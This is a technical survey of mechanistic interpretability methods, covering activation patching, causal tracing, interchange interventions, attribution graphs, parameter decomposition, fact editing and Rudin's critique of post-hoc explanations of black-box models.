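Activation patching replaces an activation with its value from a second input, chosen to differ from the first in a particular way. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". Only the landmark differs, so if copying an activation from the second prompt into the first moves the answer from "Rome" towards "Paris", that activation carries information about the landmark. Copying from an Italian version of the same sentence would instead show which activations carry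 information about the language. Patching doesn't detect parts of the model that do the same work for both prompts.

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used patching to look for the place where GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, recalls facts. They tested 1,000 prompts that the model could complete correctly. For "The Space Needle is in downtown", whose answer is "Seattle", the procedure is:

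1. Run the prompt normally and save the hidden state (the list of activations) at every token and layer.
2. Run it again with random noise added to the embeddings of "The Space Needle", which usually destroys the answer.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but put back one saved hidden state and let the later layers continue from there.

Here are the average probabilities of the right answer when the restored state was at the last token of the subject:

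| Run | Probability |
|---|---|
| Normal | 27.0% |
| Noise on the subject | 8.5% |
| Noise, with the state at the best layer restored | 15.0% |
| Noise, with the best state for each prompt restored | 19.5% |

The noise caused a drop of 18.5 percentage points. Restoring the state at around the 15th layer recovered 6.5 of them, or about 35%. Restoring the best state for each prompt recovered about 60%, but this figure overstates the recovery because the best state was chosen after seeing the results.

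A restored hidden state contains everything the model has computed at that token, so layers before the 15th may have produced the effect. To narrow this down, Meng and colleagues restored only the outputs of the MLP layers, the parts of the model that process each token separately. Restoring a single MLP output had almost no effect, but restoring a run of ten, centred on the 17th layer, raised the average to 15.0%. They concluded that the middle MLP layers recall facts about the subject.

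*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) tested this conclusion on 145 pairs of prompts, replacing the noise with the name of a different landmark, such as the Colosseum for the Eiffel Tower. The peak in the MLP layers hardly stood out with swapped names and was two to five times higher with noise.

Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise puts the model into states it doesn't normally reach. In the task with Mary and John, noise made an attention head, a unit that moves information between tokens, look harmful, although earlier evidence showed that the head helps. They don't dismiss results obtained with noise, and on some arithmetic tasks the swaps gave sharper peaks than noise did. But a claim about where a model recalls facts is weak if it depends on how the experimenter damaged the prompt.

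### When either of two nodes is enough

Patching can run in either direction. *Noising* copies activations from the altered prompt into the original one to see what breaks the answer, and *denoising* copies them the other way to see what restores it. Meng and colleagues' experiment was denoising. The two directions can give opposite results, as happens if we treat x1 and x2 as nodes that feed h, with (1, 1) as the original and (0, 0) as the altered input:

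| Test | Copy x1 only | Copy x2 only | Copy both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noising: start at (1, 1), copy in 0 | Output stays at 1 | Output stays at 1 | Output falls to 0 |
| Denoising: start at (0, 0), copy in 1 | Output rises to 1 | Output rises to 1 | Output rises to 1 |

Heimersheim and Nanda call this an OR gate, for which denoising works better. For an AND gate, such as ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1), noising either node makes the answer wrong, but denoising only one node does not restore it.

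Philosophers call the situation at (1, 1) *overdetermination*, meaning that an effect has several causes, each sufficient on its own. In a standard example, Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle at the same moment. Either rock alone would have broken the bottle, so a test that removes one rock at a time finds no cause.

Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, argues that interpretability research overlooks causes in the same way. Engineers can often remove many parameters from a network without much loss of performance, so redundancy seems to be common, and experiments that ablate one component at a time probably miss causes. Some kinds of information may also be more redundant than others, in which case these omissions would bias our picture of the network.

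Mueller concedes that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. The effects of causes in a network usually add together, so each cause has some measurable effect. The two-input network does this at (0.2, 0.3), where removing x1 lowers the output by 0.2. Its inputs become redundant only when their total passes 1. But researchers often discard components whose effects fall below a threshold, so they can miss causes that are only partly redundant.

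Testing every combination of nodes would solve the problem, but it quickly becomes impractical as the combinations get larger. GPT-2 Small has 144 attention heads, which form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples. Mueller recommends activating nodes that are off as well as ablating nodes that are on, and searching for sets of nodes step by step.

### Components that seem to take over

Language models also seem to compensate when someone removes a component. Wang and colleagues identified three "Name Mover" heads that copy the name "Mary" to the output. They measured performance by subtracting the model's raw score for the wrong name from its score for the right one, and the difference averaged 3.56. Removing all three heads lowered it by only 5%. Eight other heads, which the researchers named Backup Name Movers, then had the largest direct effects on the answer.

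Mueller classifies this as *preemption*, which is related to overdetermination and occurs when one cause prevents another from having its effect. If Suzy's rock breaks a bottle before Billy's arrives, Billy's has no effect, but it would have broken the bottle if she had missed. Researchers can find backup components by removing the main component and then testing the others.

Backups complicate the question of whether a *circuit*, a subset of components that supposedly performs a task, is the whole story. Wang and colleagues' circuit had 26 heads and reached 87% of the model's performance when they ablated all the other heads. They added a stricter test called completeness, which removes a set of heads K from both the circuit and the full model and compares the results:

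incompleteness = | performance of circuit without K − performance of model without K |

At (1, 1), a "circuit" containing only x1 reproduces the output of the two-input network. If we then remove x1 from both, the circuit gives 0 and the network still gives 1, which shows that the circuit is missing a node. Wang and colleagues' circuit matched the model well when they removed random sets or whole classes of heads. But a search for the worst sets found gaps between the two of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's original score difference, so the circuit leaves out something important.

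Wang and colleagues suggested that backups come from dropout, a training method that switches off random nodes. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar compensation in models trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the only cause. Heimersheim and Nanda cite that paper as showing that compensation makes up for about 70% of the lost effect.

Part of the compensation may come from a normalisation step that rescales activations to a standard size. If removing a head shrinks the activations' total size from 10 to 9.8, normalisation makes everything that remains about 2% larger than before. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) estimates that this offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though counting negative values as zero raises this average.

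In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) offer a different explanation, in which no component takes over. Suppose a component adds 10 to a score. If a normally silent backup adds 7 when that component is removed, the score falls by 3, from 10 to 7. The score also falls by 3 if there is no backup but another component always subtracts 70% of whatever the first one adds. The normal score is then 10 − 7 = 3, and removing the first component takes both contributions to 0. Ahmad and colleagues call the subtracting component a counterweight.

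Deleting the first component completely doesn't distinguish a counterweight from a backup that switches on, but weakening it gradually can. A counterweight's contribution should change in proportion, while a backup should stay silent until some threshold. Ahmad and colleagues model the contribution of a component r as

contribution of r = own + γ · λ

Here λ is 1 when the first component's signal is normal, 0 when it is absent and −1 when it is reversed. The number γ is negative for a counterweight, and "own" is the part of the contribution that doesn't depend on the first component.

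They tested this in October 2026 on four models with about 7 to 9 billion parameters, which had to judge statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for 53 to 57% of the margin between the right and wrong answers. Of 81 later components, 68 responded reliably to changes in those neurons, and 52 of these were counterweights. One neuron in Gemma-2-9B lowered the margin by 2.1 in the normal model and raised it by 3.9 after the researchers weakened and then reversed the signal. Lines fitted at three values of λ also predicted the responses at values in between, explaining 65 to 91% of the variation, depending on the model.

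These results are good evidence that some apparent repair is an opposition that was there all along, but they don't justify the paper's claim that self-repair has a single explanation. The researchers used only one task and selected components whose weights promoted or suppressed words about truth and falsity. In GPT-2 Small, three of the ten heads they could test didn't follow the rule. The paper is also a preprint from a company's laboratory, and other groups haven't had time to repeat the work.

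### Testing for a variable in an algorithm

Ablation and patching can show that a node matters without showing what it represents. Atticus Geiger and colleagues introduced a stricter test, the *interchange intervention*, which compares the network with a stated algorithm. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) sets out the theory behind it. The researcher writes down an algorithm with a named intermediate variable and proposes a node that plays the variable's part. The test then has three steps:

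1. Choose a base input and a source input.
2. Run the network on the base input with the node's activation copied from the source, and run the algorithm on the base input with the variable's value copied from the source.
3. Check whether the two outputs agree.

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of input pairs for which the network and the proposed algorithm agree. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) describes it as a graded measure of faithfulness, so a proposed algorithm can be partly right.

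We can compare the two-input network with the algorithm "find the shortfall of the total from 1, then subtract it from 1", where h corresponds to the shortfall. With the base (0, 0) and the source (1, 1), the copied value is 0 in both the network and the algorithm, and both output 1. They agree for all 16 base-source pairs of inputs made of 0s and 1s, and for fractional inputs too.

The alternative network, ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1), behaves differently under this test. For the same base and source, copying its first hidden node gives 2 − 0 = 2, and copying its second gives 0 − 1 = −1. The algorithm gives 1, so neither node is the shortfall. The test detects a difference in mechanism even though the two networks' outputs can differ only when an input is negative.

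But if we copy both hidden nodes together, the output is 2 − 1 = 1, and the alternative network passes every test. The two nodes jointly determine the shortfall, even though neither computes it alone. Researchers have to allow for such combinations because a network may spread a variable over many nodes. They often search for directions in latent space and exchange only the part of the activations that lies along them. Asiaee notes that a search method of this kind made interchange interventions practical for large language models.

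### Activations the network never produces

An intervention can put a network into a state that no input would cause, and we may learn little about its normal computation from how it behaves there. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) argues for copying activations from real inputs, since zeros and means may be too far from any activations the model produces. But even copied activations can form a combination that no input would produce.

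Take the two nodes from the whitening example, which have variances of 1 and a correlation of 0.8. Starting from (1, 1), copying the value −1 into the second node gives the rare pair (1, −1). The Mahalanobis distance measures how unusual a pair is by taking the covariance Σ into account:

D = √( (a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ) )

For the point (1, 1), D is 1.05, and for (1, −1) it is 3.16.

*reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score other models' answers, uses this distance to flag suspicious patches, those whose activations have D above 2. It treats a flagged patch as harmful if its effect is at least 10% of the original difference in output. According to *reward-lens*, *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) shows that some large patching effects come from circuits the model never uses on normal inputs.

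This check is a useful warning, but it can't show whether an effect is genuine, because an important node will also have a large effect under an abnormal patch. The threshold also has to depend on the number of nodes. In a layer with 100 nodes and normally distributed activations, a typical point has a D of about 10.

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes a subtler version of the problem, which affects patching along a direction. For example, node d might be 1 for one kind of prompt and −1 for another, but not be used by any later node. Node m might affect the output but be 0 for both kinds of prompt. Copying either node alone would then not change the output.

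Next, we copy only the part of the activations along the diagonal direction (1, 1). The difference between the two prompts is (−2, 0), and its part along the diagonal is (−1, −1), so the patch moves the activations from (1, 0) to (0, −1). Node m is now −1, and the output changes. The patch has used the information in d to switch on a normally dormant pathway through m. Someone who saw only the changed output would conclude that the network uses the diagonal direction to distinguish the prompts.

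Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as "illusions" under this definition. They attribute the cases found in practice to the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. The disagreement is narrow, since Makelov and colleagues ask only for more evidence that a direction is faithful and don't reject patching along directions. In the example, faithfulness is easy to check by recording m on ordinary prompts, where it never varies. In a large model the two parts of a direction are harder to separate, so a successful patch shows that the direction can control the output but not that the network normally uses it.

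### Several algorithms can pass

The alternative network passes the test for the shortfall algorithm if its two hidden nodes are treated as one variable. It also passes the test for "find the total, then subtract any excess over 1", with one node for the total and the other for the excess. Interventions alone don't determine which description is right.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for such cases systematically in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*. They trained networks on logical functions of true-or-false inputs, and kept the networks small enough that they could list every candidate explanation. They found several circuits that reproduced the same behaviour, several interpretations of a single circuit, and several algorithms that matched the same network under interventions. A single algorithm could also match different parts of one network.

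These networks are tiny, so the experiments don't show how many rival explanations a large model has. A larger network probably has at least as many, because it has more parts to combine. Méloux and colleagues point to a proposal that an explanation should satisfy several complementary criteria, which would eliminate some of the rivals.

If several explanations predict the same results for every change a user wants to make, the user can choose the simplest. But an engineer who wants to edit the shortfall in the alternative network has no single node to edit.

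Researchers usually look for variables along straight directions in latent space. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) argues that if they allow any mapping between activations and variables, causal abstraction becomes vacuous.

To see why, take a network that outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is on. Let D be the answer, and test the absurd claim that the *input layer* already contains D. A flexible map can rewrite the inputs (x1, x2) as (D, x1) without losing information. With the base (0, 0) and the source (0, 1), copying D gives (1, 0) in the new form. The map translates this back to the inputs (0, 1), and the network outputs 1, as the algorithm predicts. All 16 pairs of base and source pass because the map computes D, although the network hasn't computed anything at that point. A rotation of the axes couldn't do this, because D isn't a weighted sum of x1 and x2.

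The paper reports interchange intervention accuracies above 80% for nonlinear maps on *randomly initialised* models, which have learned nothing. Using only linear maps reduces this problem, but they would miss any information that networks store nonlinearly. A sensible control, similar to the randomisation test for attribution maps, is to fit the same kind of map to a random network and give little weight to the trained network's accuracy unless it is clearly higher.

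### Chains of nodes and attribution graphs

A fuller explanation would connect the nodes into chains, but effects don't always pass along a chain. For example, let node b copy node a, and let the output be b − a. Changing a changes b, and changing b alone changes the output, but changing a leaves the output at 0 because its two effects cancel. Mueller therefore recommends reading each link in a diagram as a local relationship unless all the influence passes through one node.

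Diagrams that keep only the nodes with a large effect on the output have the opposite problem. Earlier researchers had studied how Pythia 70M, a small language model, continues numbered lists, and found a feature for "the next item" with no links leading into it. Mueller searched again for nodes that changed that feature's activation, rather than the final answer, and found a chain from features for particular numbers, through features for number sequences, to features for *increasing* sequences.

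Anthropic's researchers developed a way to draw such chains for much larger models. Their method, which they introduced in *Circuit Tracing* in March 2025, produces *attribution graphs* that show how features contribute to one another and to the answer for one prompt. It combines attribution with interventions:

1. The researchers train a "cross-layer transcoder" to imitate the model's MLP layers. It works with a list of features, as a sparse autoencoder does, but it predicts what the MLP layers produce instead of reconstructing its own input. Putting it in place of those layers gives a *replacement model*.
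2. For one prompt, they freeze the attention patterns and the normalisation at the values these had in the original run. Each feature's input is then a weighted sum of contributions from earlier features.
3. They score every link between features. If a feature has an activation of 2 and a weight of 0.5 on a later feature, it contributes 1.
4. They change features in the original model to test whether the graph predicts the result.

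Because the frozen model is linear between features, saturation doesn't distort the scores in step 3, and the scores don't depend on a path between two inputs. But they are exact only for the replacement model, so step 4 is necessary. For example, if a graph shows a "Texas" feature contributing to the answer "Austin", suppressing that feature in the original model should make "Austin" less likely.

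In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Anthropic's researchers applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model released in October 2024. They treat the graphs as sources of hypotheses, which they check by changing the features. The graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples in the paper are successes. This share is their own judgement of how useful the graphs were, not how accurate. Two months later, Anthropic released software for making the graphs on popular open models. The announcement, *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), says the graphs only partially reveal a model's steps.

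Because the attention patterns are frozen, a graph can show that information moved from "Dallas" to the end of a sentence, but not why the attention heads moved it there. Suppressing a feature may also leave the answer unchanged because another pathway compensates, or change it by putting the network in an unusual state. And each graph covers one prompt, so finding the algorithm behind a class of prompts requires comparing many graphs and testing which links they share.

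## What the methods say about the parameters

An attribution graph covers only one prompt because it describes activations, which change with every input. The parameters stay the same, so an explanation of them would apply to every input.

In the two-input network, two weights and a bias determine h for every possible input, but a record of activations covers only the inputs someone tried. If the two values in each of those inputs added up to at least 1, h would be 0 throughout the record. Weights of −5 and −5 would then fit the record as well as the real weights of −1 and −1, although they give a different activation at (0.1, 0.1).

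Each of the three kinds of method gives only partial information about the parameters. At (0.2, 0.3), the gradient for x1 is 1, which is the product of the weight from x1 into h (−1) and the weight out of h (−1). The gradient gives this product but not the individual weights. An intervention that raises h by 1 lowers the output by 1, which shows that the outgoing weight is −1. But it overwrites the value that the incoming weights produced, so it gives no information about them. A counterfactual input gives one point on a boundary that depends on all five parameters.

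Concept whitening changes the network's parameters, but its labels describe activations. Labeling a node "airplane" doesn't explain how the earlier weights turn pixels into the node's activation, or how the later weights use that activation.

### Different parameters, same function

Reading the weights directly has its own problem, which is that a single weight has no fixed meaning. If we double the weights and bias of h and halve its outgoing weight, the two-input network becomes

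f(x1, x2) = 1 − 0.5·ReLU(2 − 2x1 − 2x2)

At (0.2, 0.3), h is now 1 instead of 0.5, but the output is still 0.5. The two versions agree for every input because ReLU(αz) = α·ReLU(z) for any positive α. *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* (2026) gives the general rule that multiplying a hidden node's incoming weights and bias by α, and dividing its outgoing weights by α, leaves the function unchanged. With α = 1,000, the incoming weights become 1,000 times larger without affecting the output, so the size of a weight is a poor guide to its importance.

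The order of the nodes is arbitrary too. Swapping two nodes in a layer, along with their weights, changes the stored parameters but not the function the network computes. A layer of 512 nodes has 512! possible orders, a number with 1,167 digits. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) notes that reordering preserves the network's output with any activation function, while rescaling relies on ReLU. Node 137 in one training run therefore has no particular connection to node 137 in another.

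*Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (2019) shows that it is often possible to recover a network's parameters from its behaviour, up to rescaling and reordering. Other networks have further "hidden" symmetries. For example, if h is never negative, a later node that computes ReLU(−1 − h) is never active, so its outgoing weight could be anything. Experiments in *Hidden symmetries of ReLU networks* (2023) suggest that randomly initialised networks are more likely to have hidden symmetries when they are deeper, and less likely when their width and number of inputs grow together.

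The data can leave even more undecided. If x1 and x2 are always equal in the data, weights of −2 and 0 into h give the same outputs there as −1 and −1. But the two pairs give different functions, because at (0, 1), which never occurs in the data, the first pair gives an output of 0 and the second gives 1.

A sound interpretation of a network's parameters must stay the same when the network is rescaled or reordered. For this reason, *An Embedding of ReLU Networks and an Analysis of their Identifiability* (2021) argues for a mathematical representation of parameters that ignores scale. In the two-input network, the statement "the weight from x1 is −1" fails this test because rescaling can change the weight to −2. The activation of h also fails because the same rescaling doubles it. The products of incoming and outgoing weights pass because they equal 1 before rescaling and (−2)·(−0.5) = 1 after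 it. The ratios between the incoming weights and the bias also stay the same. Together, these products and ratios support the statement "the output rises at a rate of 1 with the total of the inputs, until the total reaches 1".

### Splitting the parameters into components

Working out such statements one node at a time is impractical in a large network, especially if a single computation involves many nodes. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) propose treating all the parameters as one long list and splitting it into a sum of *components*, which are lists of the same length. They give the example of a network that stores the fact that the sky is blue. The weights that store this fact may be scattered over several layers, but one component could contain them all. Removing that component should not change the network's output on inputs that don't require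 the fact.

Their method, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), trains the components P1, P2, … to minimise three losses:

faithfulness loss = mean squared difference between θ and Σc Pc

minimality loss = D( f(x; θ), f(x; κ(x)) )

simplicity loss = Σ |λ|^p, over the active components

Here θ is the original list of parameters, and κ(x) is the sum of the k components with the highest attribution scores for the input x. D measures the difference between two outputs. The singular values λ measure how strongly a component's weight matrices act along each of their independent directions, and p is between 0 and 1. The third loss favours matrices that act along few directions, and a matrix that acts along only one has *rank one*.

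"Faithfulness" here means that the components add up to the original parameters. This is stricter than requiring them to reproduce the network's outputs, since different parameters can give the same outputs.

The earlier example of three concepts in two nodes shows what the method looks for. The weight matrix has one column for each concept:

W = [[1, −0.5, −0.5], [0, 0.87, −0.87]]

We can split W into three rank-one components that add up to W, each keeping a different column and setting the others to zero. If only concept A is present, the network multiplies the other two columns by 0, so it needs only the first component. Standard matrix factorisations can't find this split because they give a two-row matrix at most two components.

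Braun and colleagues tested APD on toy networks of this kind, with 5 features in 2 nodes and 40 features in 10. The components pointed in almost exactly the right directions, with average cosines of 0.998 and 0.996, but they were about 11% and 7% too short. Another network used 50 hidden nodes to compute x + ReLU(x) separately for 100 inputs. APD found a component for each of the 100 functions, though some components also contributed to a second function. This happened more often in a network that split the 50 nodes between two layers.

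### Replacing attribution with random removal

APD needs a lot of memory, because every component is as large as the whole network. The user also has to guess k, and the attributions can be wrong. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, cite the parameter-randomisation tests described earlier as one reason to distrust them. Their successor method, SPD, splits each weight matrix into rank-one pieces called *subcomponents*. It also trains small networks to predict how important each piece is for a given input, on a scale g from 0 to 1. During training, it multiplies each piece by a random number m:

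m = g + (1 − g)·r, with r drawn evenly between 0 and 1

If g is 1, the piece stays intact. If g is 0, the network's output should survive the removal of any fraction of it. The full loss is

faithfulness loss + β1·(output error with random removal) + β2·(the same error, altering one layer at a time) + β3·Σ g^p

The last term is necessary because training could otherwise declare every piece important.

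Removing random fractions of the supposedly unimportant pieces is a stricter test than removing all of them completely. If one piece adds 5 to the output and another subtracts 5, removing both changes nothing, so both would wrongly pass as unimportant in the simpler test. But removing 20% of the first and 70% of the second changes their combined contribution from 0 to 4 − 1.5 = 2.5, which shows that they do affect the output.

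On the toy networks that store more features than they have nodes, SPD's pieces had average cosine similarities of 1.000 with the correct directions, and their lengths were within about 1% of the correct values. SPD also worked on a network with three hidden layers, where APD worked poorly.

APD and SPD gave different results for the matrix that leads out of the hidden nodes in the network with 100 functions. APD split it into 100 components, one for each function. SPD found 50 pieces that were active together, which the researchers interpret as a single component. They think SPD's result is right and that APD's came from a poor choice of k. But they were unsure beforehand which result to expect, so this matrix is weak evidence that either method recovers a known mechanism.

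Both methods partly meet the requirement about rescaling. Rescaling a node changes the matching entries of every component by the same factors, so components that added up to the original parameters now add up to the rescaled ones, and removing any of them has the same effect as before. But the training losses depend on scale. An error of 0.1 in a weight of −1 adds 0.01 to the squared error. If the weight is doubled, the equivalent error is 0.2, which adds 0.04. Training could therefore produce different components for two versions of the same function.

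### Decomposing a small language model

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to a complete language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. It decomposed about 28 million of those parameters, leaving the embeddings whole. The method removes random fractions of supposedly unimportant pieces, and also searches for the combination of these pieces whose removal does the most damage.

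The decomposition in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* used 9,972 pieces, of which an average of 205 were important at each token. Keeping only the pieces marked as important raised the model's prediction loss from 2.71 to between 2.94 and 3.02, depending on the threshold. The original model had reached losses in that range after only 8 to 12% of its training.

A short explanation can be easy to follow and reproduce the model's answer, yet mislead by leaving out most of the computation. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Six pieces, which seem to carry the femaleness of "princess" and the expectation of a pronoun after "lost", are enough to raise this to 0.895. But when the search removed the most damaging combination of the other pieces, the probability fell below 0.0005. With a larger set of 150 pieces, the probability was 0.443 under the same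 kind of test.

Even the full decomposition has this weakness. When a search for damaging removals ran for 20 steps, the removals it found changed the model's predictions moderately, but when it ran for 320 steps, they changed the predictions drastically. The researchers don't know how much robustness to demand, because a test that is too strict would also reject some good explanations.

They also edited the model by hand. They picked a piece that is active at the start of emoticons and changed its output so that the model would complete them as surprised faces, such as ":o". The edit worked, but conventional fine-tuning on 947 examples made the same change with fewer side effects. The researchers acknowledge that they chose an easy case.

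The Alignment Forum post announcing *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* describes the approach as "more-or-less ready" for models people care about. The published results don't yet establish this, since even an eight-billion-parameter model is more than 100 times larger than the one studied. In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey write that decomposing large models takes vast amounts of computation, so they recover only the components that process chosen inputs and assign everything else to one catch-all component. They tested this on toy models and small language models.

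### Where to edit a fact

Meng and colleagues used their patching experiments, known as causal tracing, to find where a model seemed to store a fact and so choose which layers to edit to change it. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether causal tracing is a good guide to which layers to edit.

Hase and colleagues used ROME, Meng and colleagues' editing method, to replace 652 facts known to GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, with false ones. They measured success as the rise in the false answer's probability, divided by the largest possible rise. For example, going from 0.2 to 0.92 scores 0.72/0.8 = 0.9. If causal tracing showed where to edit, edits should have worked best in the layers where tracing located the fact. But the correlation between the tracing effect and success was −0.13 at layer 6, the usual choice, and close to zero at most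 other layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

One reason may be that there was little variation to predict, since ROME scored above 96% at every layer Hase and colleagues tested except the last. This can't be the whole explanation, because they also tried other editing methods and tasks, including erasing and strengthening facts. Across these experiments, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points.

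The result doesn't show that causal tracing located the facts wrongly. Tracing measures which activations carry information about a fact, while editing tests which parameters can change the answer. Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override information from others. The two-input network illustrates this. Suppose we want its output at (0, 0) to be 0.5 instead of 0. Changing any of three parameters will do it:

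| Edit | Output at (0, 0) | Output at (0.5, 0) | Output at (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Bias of h from 1 to 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Outgoing weight of h from −1 to −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Output bias from 1 to 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |

A successful edit doesn't show that the edited parameter was responsible for the original answer. Edits differ in their side effects, so an engineer may still have good reasons to prefer one over another.

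Later research is mixed. *LACUNA* (2026) reports that success at *unlearning* (making a model forget something) also isn't causally related to targeting the parameters that localisation methods select. By contrast, *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) notes that many applications report much better results from localised edits than from edits at random locations. It attributes this to their focus on factual knowledge, which lies mostly in MLP layers and tends to stay in the same place during further training. Circuits for skills that depend on attention move much more, so localisation results for them soon become outdated.

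These findings are compatible. Choosing from the early-to-middle MLP layers, where facts are generally easiest to edit, can work much better than choosing a layer at random, even if tracing an individual fact adds almost nothing further. *Storage Is Not Strategy* (2026) therefore treats evidence about location as one input in deciding how to intervene.

It is also difficult to check whether a localisation method is right. *LACUNA* points out that grading one method against another measures only whether they agree. It instead uses a test model in which the researchers put the knowledge into chosen parameters, so they know where it is.

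## Whether the methods give understanding

In an ordinary network, nobody knows in advance where the knowledge is, so anyone who explains such a network has to show that the explanation is right. Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that decisions about people's health and liberty should not depend on explanations of this kind, and recommends using models that people can read directly instead.

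### The case against explaining black boxes

By "explanation", Rudin means a second model that is supposed to reproduce most of a black box's behaviour. Her argument runs as follows:

1. If an explanation matched the original model everywhere, it would be the original model, and nobody would need both.
2. If it doesn't match everywhere, it is wrong for some inputs.
3. If users can't tell which inputs those are, they can trust neither the explanation nor the model.
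4. Researchers can usually build an interpretable model that is just as accurate, so there is no need to take the risk.

The opening premise is true of a network's outputs but not of its computations. One small network learned clock arithmetic by using a Fourier transform. For a 12-hour clock, the rule "add the numbers and subtract 12 if the total is 12 or more" would match such a network's outputs everywhere, yet it doesn't describe the network's method. Rudin could fairly reply that anyone who has the rule should use it and throw the network away. That is good advice for someone who wants answers, but a researcher who wants to know how the network works would still need to explain its method.

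An incomplete explanation can still be correct. "If both inputs are between 0 and 1 and add up to at least 1, the output is 1" is true of the two-input network for every input it covers. So is "you would have got the loan with an income of £45,000", if the bank has run the model to check. Rudin's objection applies to a simplified model that people use for every input, and much less to a statement with a clear scope. Attribution maps rarely have a clear scope, so users have to guess how far a map generalises, and the impossibility theorems show that such guesses can be badly wrong.

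Rudin's example of misplaced trust is an explanation model that agrees with the black box 90% of the time, and is therefore wrong 10% of the time. A bank could check whether a particular applicant is in that 10% by running both models and comparing the results. But the bank couldn't tell from this comparison whether the two models used the same information, and Rudin's argument is much stronger on that point.

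She illustrates it with COMPAS, a secret scoring system that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model that included race to the scores, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race even after accounting for age and criminal history. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and may not use race at all, except through its correlations with age and criminal history. An explanation could predict the scores well and still be wrong about what produced them. The same thing happens with the earlier model that outputs x1, in data where x1 and x2 are always equal. The explanation "the output is x2" matches every example but is wrong about which input the model uses. Running the model on (0, 1) shows the mistake, but nobody can run COMPAS on inputs of their choice outside the company that makes it.

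Explanations can also leave out too much. Rudin shows two almost identical attention maps for one photograph of a dog, one for the class "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute". The maps show where the network drew its evidence, but not why the same pixels would support both classes. Researchers usually publish only the map for the correct class, which hides the problem.

Rudin also finds counterfactual explanations inadequate, because people often have to combine a model's output with facts the model doesn't use. Her example of a model that makes this easy is a points system that predicts whether someone will be arrested within three years of release. A 30-year-old with two previous arrests, neither under a local ordinance, has 1 point and a 50.0% risk. The same person would have 2 points and a 73.1% risk at 20, and 0 points and a 26.9% risk at 45. Anyone can work out every counterfactual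 from the table of points, and a judge can see that it leaves out the seriousness of the current crime. COMPAS also leaves this out, but Rudin thinks many judges may not know that.

Complicated systems also make mistakes more likely. COMPAS requires more than 130 answers about each person. If staff mistype 1% of answers, about 73% of forms with 130 answers will have at least one error.

### What a readable model costs

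Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, at least for tables of data with meaningful columns. Her best-known evidence is a list of rules, found by an algorithm called CORELS, for predicting an arrest within two years:

- If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
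- Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

These rules and COMPAS had similar rates of correct and mistaken predictions on data from Broward County, Florida. The comparison is a good argument against secret formulas but a weaker one against neural networks, which COMPAS represents poorly. Experts designed COMPAS without a standard machine learning algorithm, and Rudin says its documentation suggests that it would be interpretable if its owners published it.

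*No silver bullet* objects that "interpretable model" has no rigorous definition and, as its full title says, that such models must be explained too. Even a short list of rules can mislead someone who reads it literally. Suppose a 30-year-old man has five prior offences. The first two rules don't apply because of his age, and the third does, so age seems to be part of the reason for the prediction. But the list predicts an arrest for anyone with more than three offences, whatever their age. A reader can work this out in a minute, which is still a great advantage over a network.

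Rudin also cites evidence from tabular data. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1%. The researchers gained more from interpreting their models, which helped them correct problems in the data and false assumptions about where the data came from. In a 2018 competition on credit data, organisers asked entrants to build a black box and then explain it, but interpretable models did just as well.

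Rudin also offers a reason to expect this. If a dataset is limited, many different models may fit it about equally well, and a large and varied set of good models probably includes a simple one. Rudin presents this as a theory, and the set may not include a simple model. For example, a thousand accurate image networks could all be too large to read. The variety also has a drawback, because equally accurate models can give contradictory explanations of the same input, as Madsen and colleagues point out.

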